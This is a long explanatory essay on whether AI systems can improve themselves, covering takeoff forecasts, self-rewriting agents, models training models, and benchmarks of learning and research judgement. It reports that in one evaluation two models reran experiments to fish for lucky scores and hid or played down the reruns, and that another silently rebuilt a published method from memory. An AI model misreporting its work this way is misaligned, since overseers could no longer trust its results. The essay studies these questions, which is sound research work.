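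Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If AI made training 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to make a model ten times larger and the rest to cut training time by two-thirds, from two months to about 20 days. Companies would also have more reason to keep runs short, because a model that took months to train might be out of date before it was finished. They could also improve models without a new run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replies that a round must eventually reach some minimum length, but nobody knows whether that is a month or an hour.

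### Nesov's twenty years

Nesov's main argument is that training is slow. Language models can already produce text 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person, but deep new skills come only with the next model, which takes weeks or months to train. Even if AI automated that whole process, computation on the chips could still take up most of the time. Smaller models would train faster, but Nesov doubts they would be good enough to run the process.

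He also expects the supply of computing power to grow more slowly from about 2032. Transistors no longer shrink much, and making more chips requires more of the specialised lithography machines that print their finest features. By then, companies will also be retiring old chips at closer to the rate they add new ones. If nobody finds a better way for AI to learn, the next large increase has to come from robots that can build factories and more robots. Nesov's schedule follows.

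1. Between 2028 and 2032, AI automates the building of its successors.
2. By 2030 to 2034, it makes robots useful for most kinds of work.
3. By 2034 to 2039, industry run by robots and AI can produce as much computing power as human industry.
4. That industry doubles in size every year. Ten doublings multiply its capacity by about 1,000, which takes until 2044 to 2050.

Nesov thinks that with 1,000 times more computing power, research that would have taken centuries would take months, and AI would find whatever new learning method it still needed. He therefore expects takeoff by 2060 unless a ban, pause or other disruption prevents it.

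Commenters disputed the schedule. One argued that chipmakers would respond to the shortage by building more capacity and that Chinese firms and Google's own chips would fill much of the gap. Nesov answered that all of these sources depend on the same few lithography machines. Another commenter expected investors to start mass-producing robots before AI made the robots profitable, as they had done with data centres, which would bring the later dates forward by a few years. The thousandfold speed-up is also doubtful, because the steps of a training run have to happen in order. A thousand times more chips would allow many more runs at once without making each run a thousand times shorter.

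The weakest part of Nesov's argument is the assumption that AI as good as human researchers, running on the largest stock of computing power ever built, might find no fundamentally better way to learn for more than a decade. If major insights continued to arrive once every five years on average, the chance of none in eighteen years would be under 3%. The chance of fewer than three would be about 30%, so the delay is more plausible if several are needed. These odds fit Nesov's own view of the scenario, which he calls "not too unlikely" and does not offer as his main forecast.

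### The steps that AI does not take over

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that speeding up part of a job helps only until the rest of the job takes up nearly all the time. If p is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster AI does it, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work of developing AI. If it does that part 10 times faster, the whole process runs about 5.3 times faster, and if it does it 100 times faster, the whole process runs about 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the whole process would run only 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before.

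Lambert applies the law to large numbers of agents. Suppose that 5% of a research project has to happen in sequence. A hundred agents could finish the project about 17 times faster than one agent, but 10,000 could finish it only about 20 times faster. The agents are also so similar that many would try the same things. Someone has to direct them, too. A good researcher can keep three or four agents busy, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains.

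Lambert gives two more reasons why people will remain in the process. First, agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, software that was supposed to design models automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. Second, he thinks executives are unlikely to let AI decide how to spend billions of dollars' worth of computing power, although he considers this a minor obstacle by itself.

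The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects human work to remain even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. He thinks people would still do the hard-to-describe work between those tasks, such as noticing that two teams are solving the wrong problem. AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but he says they ship products only moderately faster. He also considers the human bottleneck useful because it gives people a chance to stay in control.

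Amdahl's law is correct, but the limit it sets on the speed-up depends on how much of the work is automated. Automating 95% of the work instead of 90% raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 20, and automating 97.5% raises it to 40. Each time AI takes over half of the remaining work, the maximum doubles, and at 100% there is no maximum. The law is therefore a strong argument against an explosion while people still do an essential part of the work, but it doesn't predict how long they will keep doing it.

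This is also where the sceptics' model differs most from Forethought's. In the growth equation, a thousand times more researchers at λ = 0.6 make progress 63 times faster, and adding more always helps a little. Under Amdahl's law, if 10% of the work is untouched, the gain can't exceed tenfold however many researchers are added. The choice between these models depends partly on AI's skill, which may improve, and partly on experiments and training runs, which take time however skilled the AI is. The physical limits are therefore a better long-term argument than the human ones.

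*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* emphasises how long it takes to put AI to use across an economy, where robots, factories and human institutions all have to change. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform society within months. It is a weaker argument against a self-improvement loop inside a single company, unless AI needs experience of the outside world to keep getting better.

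### How fast progress could be without running away

A loop that slows down can still be very fast at first. When AI takes over research, the workforce might grow from thousands of leading researchers to the equivalent of millions. Forethought guesses that this could cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two, before any feedback begins. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

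Many forecasts that sound like runaway improvement would also fit self-improvement that does not run away. Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so his forecast requires roughly a sixfold speed-up. Amdahl's law allows this once AI has taken over about 83% of the work. His forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is more ambitious, but a large temporary speed-up might be enough for that too, depending on how much progress it requires.

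Lambert's prediction that progress will be closer to linear is hard to test, because whether progress looks linear depends on how we measure ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen in a roughly straight line. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is roughly exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

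Changes in the doubling time are easier to interpret when progress is measured in a natural unit, such as the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. In Forethought's examples, if the first doubling takes a month, the second takes 41 days at r = 0.7 and 19 days at r = 3. A company that had fully automated its research and tracked this measure could tell those cases apart within about two months. If r were closer to 1, it would need to watch several more doublings.

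## Can current systems learn and extend themselves?

Every estimate of how fast a self-improvement loop would run assumes that AI can close the loop. People who think today's systems can already learn and extend themselves point to four different things:

- A program rewrites its own scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model whose weights stay fixed.
- A model changes its own weights.
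- A model trains another model, or improves the process that produces one.
- A model gets better through experience while it is in use.

Clark's version of the argument depends on models training other models. Each new model has to be better than the one that trained it and able to train a better one in turn. Friedenbach's version depended on learning through experience, because his seed AI had to learn whatever skills it lacked. Clark's agents may also need some of this learning on long research projects. Neither version strictly needs a program that edits its own scaffold or a model that edits its own weights, but both kinds of self-editing could help, and researchers can study them in small, controlled experiments.

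### Rewriting the scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts from a single coding agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

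1. Choose an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Show a second model, OpenAI's o1, the record of a task that the agent failed, and ask for one general improvement to the agent's code.
3. Have the agent make that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it is among the best.
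5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice in the first step is random but weighted. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working offspring, its weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to be the next parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has four offspring, it is only about twice as likely. Weak agents keep a small chance because their descendants sometimes perform well. The best agent in the main run descended from two versions that had scored worse than their own parents.

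That run raised the score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a similar run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace a few lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. When the original agent made all the changes, progress slowed early, so the later agents were better at improving agents. The new scaffold also helped models that were not used in the search, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%.

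This is recursive self-improvement in a limited sense, because the model inside the scaffold never changed. The starting agent was also deliberately crude. Its editing tool could only overwrite whole files, so part of the gain came from rediscovering features that human engineers had already built into their agents. The run took about two weeks and $22,000 to roughly match the best open-source agent the benchmark's organisers had checked. Better models have since raised SWE-bench scores to about 94%, and rearranging the tools around Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems unlikely to achieve that.

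People had written the instructions for the second step, and the system could not edit them. Jenny Zhang also led a follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), that removed this restriction. It puts the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the improvements into one program, all of which the system can rewrite. OpenCog's developers had wanted something similar from their self-rewriting store of knowledge. *Hyperagents* used ordinary Python code and a language model.

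One experiment in the follow-up directly tested whether a system can get better at improving things. The researchers first let improvers develop on two jobs, predicting which papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze each improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for an unrelated job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The score rose from 0 to 0.63. Improvers from the older system, which people had adapted to the first two jobs, achieved nothing on the third. Among other things, the successful improvers had written themselves a tool for tracking scores and a memory of what had worked.

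This is good evidence that a program can acquire a general skill at improving programs, though the size of the gain is misleading. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. In a longer test of 200 attempts, the improvers could keep changing themselves. The experienced ones reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience gave the improvers a head start but did not clearly raise the level they ended at, and runaway improvement needs that level to keep rising. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement.

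Other groups have extended the approach. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor that judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and another that rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### Changing the weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, some control over its own training. Their method, SEAL, aims to make the model learn a passage of text so that it can later answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

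1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A standard training procedure updates the weights on the passage and the statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The researchers repeat this with several self-edits for each passage, then train the model to write more like the ones that helped most.

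Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of learning to write better statements, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

The model had learned how to prepare material for itself, which is useful for a system that has to learn while in use. But further rounds added little. When the researchers fed it one passage after another, it gradually got worse at the earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Sutton considers it curable.

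The model also controlled less of the process than the word "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code. In SEAL and in the follow-up's experiments, the model could choose only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure did the rest. People also supplied the questions used to judge the self-edits. A company that wanted a model to learn from its daily work would need some other way to tell whether an update had helped.

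### Training another model

The most publicised example of one model training another came in July 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* in The Decoder, Luna had finished its first phase of training and still needed post-training, the later phase that gives a model particular skills and behaviour. A researcher gave Sol, the largest model in the family, a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. One of OpenAI's researchers said an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

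Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, then clarified that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol adapted it to a smaller model and ran the job. Liu said this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, and he still considered Sol's work a huge deal.

Sol's run saved real work, but the job was much easier than building a successor. Sol had a proven recipe, whereas agents on PostTrainBench had to work out a training method for themselves. Sol was also training a model weaker than itself, and runaway self-improvement requires training a stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Still, nothing in the task obviously prevents a model from running the same script on a larger one. Sol's run leaves open whether people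 or models will write the next recipe once copying the last one is no longer enough.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, improves the process that produces its own successors. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the procedure. An engineer supplies instructions, a working program, and an evaluator that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly takes earlier programs from a database, has language models propose changes, and compiles and scores the results. It adds the best correct programs to the database, while keeping enough variety that the search does not fill up with near-copies.

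AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models, and it has improved part of the code that trains them. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also proposed a change to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, which engineers adopted after checking that the circuit still worked correctly. Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

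The loop from Gemini to AlphaEvolve and back to Gemini exists, but it is weak. The kernel runs 23% faster, so it takes about 19% less time. Since that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel must have used about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. AlphaEvolve can move on to other parts of the code, and many small savings add up. But cutting training time by 1% doesn't make the model any better at proposing the next change. For that, Google has to use the savings to train a better model.

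In all these cases people supplied a good deal.

| System | Goal and score | Starting point | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (SWE-bench run) | Programming tasks with ready-made tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a simple agent, and o1 to suggest changes | About $22,000 of model use |
| SEAL | Passages with questions and answers | Qwen2.5-7B and a fixed training procedure | 30–45 seconds to train and test each self-edit |
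| Sol training Luna | A researcher's request | A partly trained Luna and most of the configuration | OpenAI's chips, from which Sol chose |
| AlphaEvolve | Instructions and an evaluator from an engineer | Gemini and a working program | Google's data centres |

Clark's forecast would come true even if somebody had to type "build a better model" before the AI did it, so human goal-setting is a weak objection. The reliance on a score is a bigger problem. Each of the three systems that search for improvements relies on a test that quickly distinguishes good changes from bad ones, and no such test exists for building a better frontier model. Companies use dozens of imperfect tests and may discover a weakness only after release.

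A self-improving system also cannot safely write its own test, as Eurisko showed decades ago when one of its rules credited itself. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could rewrite nearly everything except the scoring and the choice of parents, which their designers kept them from changing, partly for safety.

### Practice at a board game

The most informative test of learning while in use is EBR-bench, which Epoch AI introduced in July 2026. Models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised how to win. The game runs almost entirely on cards, so difficulty interpreting images is not much of a handicap, and it rewards long-term strategy and careful tactics. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the section used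 in the test.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results. Each model got the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the same section of the game 10 or 30 times. It could keep notes and was told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count, so it could experiment in the earlier ones without hurting its score. There were 21 objectives, and an expert had completed 20. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the expert's.

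The models repeatedly chased objectives while creatures and obstacles damaged them. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so this mistake shortened their days. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets around 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. They also tried few of the possible decks, although a strong deck can score twice as much as a weak one. A person who had played 20 times would probably have noticed both problems.

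Newer models did score higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. To separate the two, Epoch AI later began to compute a learning score:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two when the model gets only two

A model that plays well from the start gets no credit for it here, because its ability counts equally in both terms.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, learning scores in July were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five of 21 objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI had cut the number of runs per model from ten to five, so the smaller gains may be partly luck, but the gain of five is harder to explain that way.

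Performance rose even faster than learning. Over the summer, Epoch AI had paid 15 people to learn the game under similar conditions, and 13 of them stayed with it. After GPT-6 Astra was released in September, the average score of frontier models passed the median person's, and some runs matched the best person's. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, which Epoch AI then banned because it let players skip most of what the test was meant to measure.

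The ban is reasonable for a test of broad learning, but I would not count the trick against Astra. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting everything it could do, and finding such overlooked uses is often valuable in research. But we can't tell from a perfect score whether Astra learned the trick by playing or worked it out from the card's text, and only the first would be learning from experience.

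### Can notes, long context and retraining stand in for continual learning?

These models' weights did not change while they played. Anything they learned was stored in their notes or in the text still in their context windows. Supporters of the components claim can therefore argue that notes and context are enough, without a breakthrough in continual learning. Opponents think these substitutes leave out most of what a person gains from practice.

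Notes are now the best-supported approach. The evidence includes the October learning scores and the memory that the hyperagents wrote for themselves. In one entry, an agent recorded that an earlier version had judged papers accurately but too harshly, that another was better balanced but less accurate, and that the next should combine the two. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes similar note-taking in small games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans, and chose which notes to carry forward.

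But a model also has to be able to use notes. In July, Epoch AI gave models an experienced player's advice, and they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so their own poor note-taking was not the whole problem. A later guide with explicit steps helped more, which suggests that the models were better at following instructions than at turning general advice into good play. People also struggle to apply advice, but they get better at it with practice, whereas a language model's weights do not change as it plays.

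An outside audit of EBR-bench found that models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It also argued that the set-up made learning harder than necessary, for example by not warning a model before the software shortened its history. Epoch AI agreed that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. It declined to force models to tidy their notes, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability being tested. That seems right to me for judging what agents can do unaided, but someone trying to build the best possible research agent would force the tidying.

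Keeping more history in context does not reliably improve a model's performance. When the history gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. In August, Epoch AI compared models whose history was summarized after 250,000 tokens with the same models using about 90% of their full context, usually over three times as much. Claude Fable 5 did about 12 percentage points better with the longer history. GPT-5.5 did 13 points worse, and two Claude Opus models did slightly worse. For most of these models, a good summary worked at least as well as the full record.

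Frequent retraining is the hardest of the three to judge, because nobody seems to have tested it directly. Developers do release models often. OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in August, a month after the first ones. New models can also improve quickly at a particular kind of task. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, frontier models went within months from barely winning to winning over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But frequent releases don't show that each version learned from the work the previous one did.

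SEAL suggests, on a small scale, what such retraining would involve. Training on the raw passages taught the model almost nothing, so a company probably wouldn't gain much by just adding its agents' logs to the training data. Rewriting the passages first helped, even when the model learned 200 of them in one batch. It then answered 43.8% of the questions, not far below its score when it learned one passage at a time. Training in batches also reduces forgetting, since developers can mix old material with new, but it doesn't help within a single long project.

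Whether the substitutes are good enough therefore depends on the work. Much of the skill in a board game lies in judging positions that never recur exactly, and that is hard to write down. AI development, however, leaves an unusually complete written record, including code, settings and the results of every experiment. Sol could post-train Luna partly because the lessons of its own post-training were already in files it could read and adapt. For that kind of work, good notes may be nearly enough.

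It is still unclear how long this sort of learning continues. Epoch AI also gave models 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but stopped in September because the extra practice made little difference. Most of those runs probably used models that were poor at learning, so the newest ones might do better. But a person in a new job usually keeps improving for years, and so far these models have only been shown to improve over an afternoon's worth of notes.

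## Can AI supply the ideas and judgement that research needs?

An agent's notes can record what happened in earlier experiments, but a person or a machine still has to decide what to try next, whether a surprising result is real, and when to abandon an approach. Researchers call this research judgement, or research taste. Clark expects that by 2028 AI will either have enough of it or manage without much. People who think an insight is still missing doubt that either will happen. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

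### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an AI can invent a training method as good as one that people recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI cut off their internet access and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one graphics chip) and a strong existing method to beat. The models then had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results on their own.

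On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out altogether. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average make a useless method look 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of twenty will make it look 1.9 points better. A company that used these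 agents would have to check everything they reported.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of SDPO from memory, without saying so, and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models did as well as the original researchers, even though they had the idea, which complicates the claim that AI has mastered the engineering and lacks only ideas.

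InnovationEval has one target so far, and no human researchers attempted the same task with the same resources. Epoch AI chose SDPO after its inventors had shown that it worked. Many other researchers were presumably looking for better training methods, and most probably found nothing as good. The results therefore show that the models fell well short of a successful human project, but not that they fell short of a typical one.

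### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. An agent worked on each paper's central question without seeing the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

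This takes expert reviewers days, but ordinary peer review is a poor alternative. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in, so the few accepted at conferences and workshops are weak evidence of AI's research ability.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credit for graphics chips.

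The agents searched the literature, repaired broken software environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one fault in the agents' own software. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on detection 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failure to five habits.

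- The agents misjudged what a convincing result requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and after a few signals failed, the second agent argued that no detector of this kind could work.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They did not start again when an approach failed. The second agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, and it never tried a new one in the 110 hours that remained.
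- They managed their resources badly. The first agent planned to explore for 42 hours and stopped after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
- They gradually lost track of their instructions, and both final papers were over the page limit.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) had already found impatience and poor resource management in older models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol did better in that it found real-world data to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left when it began to test its best idea properly.

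In this project, Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed, but in InnovationEval it hid its reruns, most likely because it had a score to raise. If so, giving agents a clear score makes them both more productive and less trustworthy.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The original authors had also spent months on their work. Members of the core team, which includes Narayanan, say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The verdicts were so clear that mild bias probably didn't decide them. The choice of questions may matter more, because a company might be able to improve its models without answering questions this open-ended.

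### Choosing experiments when the score is clear

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that models showed much better judgement on problems with quick, reliable feedback. In the test, the model acted as a researcher who could only describe experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Human experts used the same coding agent, so programming skill gave neither side an advantage.

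There are eight tasks, which include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and kept the best attempt as the standard. They then measured

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

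for both to reach the same score. A model that needs 10 hours to get where the expert got in 20 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. If the recent trend also held in frontier research, it would weaken the argument that a shortage of chips will prevent runaway improvement, since choosing experiments twice as well is worth as much as running them on chips twice as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its estimate of the chance that better experimental judgement alone would cause runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, because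 it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on their tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn found a less dramatic trend when they ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final results. By this measure, the models' performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no sign of acceleration. The models' gains in speed were mostly in matching an expert's result rather than surpassing it.

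They also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by how much each added to published work, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined published techniques, 20% tuned a standard recipe, and 8% changed the structure of an existing technique. So the absence of new components is weak evidence that AI lacks creativity. Both sets of results fit Clark's view that ordinary progress mostly consists of adjusting and combining what already exists.

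In both InnovationEval and TasteVal, models were bad at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts in TasteVal first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Another experiment bears on LeCun's claim that today's agents can't predict the outcomes of their actions. Jaffe and Sherburn described 1,173 experiments to several models, along with earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change between one experiment and the next. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because training is partly random. The models closed about half of the gap between those two errors. If the current trend continues,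 they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. Language models can therefore usefully predict the results of experiments, but they are improving at this more slowly than at most measured tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so that models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their own scores.

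Opus 4.8 took part in both studies, which helps separate the difficulty of the work from the strength of the model. Its multiplier in TasteVal, where the work had a clear score, was 0.84, too close to the best experts to distinguish them in that test. Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open question with no score, and it produced two papers that the experts clearly rejected.

### Anthropic's tests of judgement

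Anthropic gives two pieces of evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. The first is the AI safety experiment from April 2026, in which agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic compared each result with a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

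Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. That difference makes this a poor comparison of judgement, although a company that can run many agents at once cares more about the result than the hours. Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment. Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that a computer can score. Both descriptions are fair, since people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents did the rest.

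The second test is closer to everyday research. Anthropic searched records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

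The choice of moments favors the model. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 moments, the researcher makes 200 mistakes. If we test the model only on those 200, it chooses well in 160 and wins 80% of the comparisons, even though the two are equally good. If we picked the model's mistakes instead, the researcher would win 80%. A model that chose well only 64% of the time would match Mythos Preview's score against this researcher, despite being clearly worse. In practice, moments that confuse a researcher probably confuse the model too, which makes the effect smaller.

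The judging gives the model a further advantage. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led off course, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it never came to light. Anthropic accepts that the test doesn't compare models and researchers on equal terms and uses it to track models over time, which is reasonable because every model was tested on the same moments. But with 129 cases, each score has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the rise from 51% to 64%, though encouraging, could be a good deal smaller than it looks.

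### Work that only people can score

METR's November tests included some work that a computer can't mark. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also scored philosophical arguments, less well than people did.

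Failure at designing evaluations matters more for self-improvement than failure at philosophy, because self-improving systems depend on tests. If AI can't yet write those tests, people have to keep writing them, and make them harder each time the models improve. A result of zero could change quickly, though, because the best design may have come close to succeeding.

In *TASTE*, a different benchmark from TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude and asked them to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 got 60% right, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would get 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

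The researchers themselves found this difficult. They agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing their preferences. Agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues limited the comparison to cases where researchers felt strongly and gave clearly different scores. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures whether models share experts' opinions, which may be wrong.

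Choosing a question from scratch seems to be harder still. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a specialist workshop but below that of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

The way models are trained explains the gap between these results and those on scored tasks. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer at once. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take a year to see how the choice turned out, and even then people may disagree about whether it was good.

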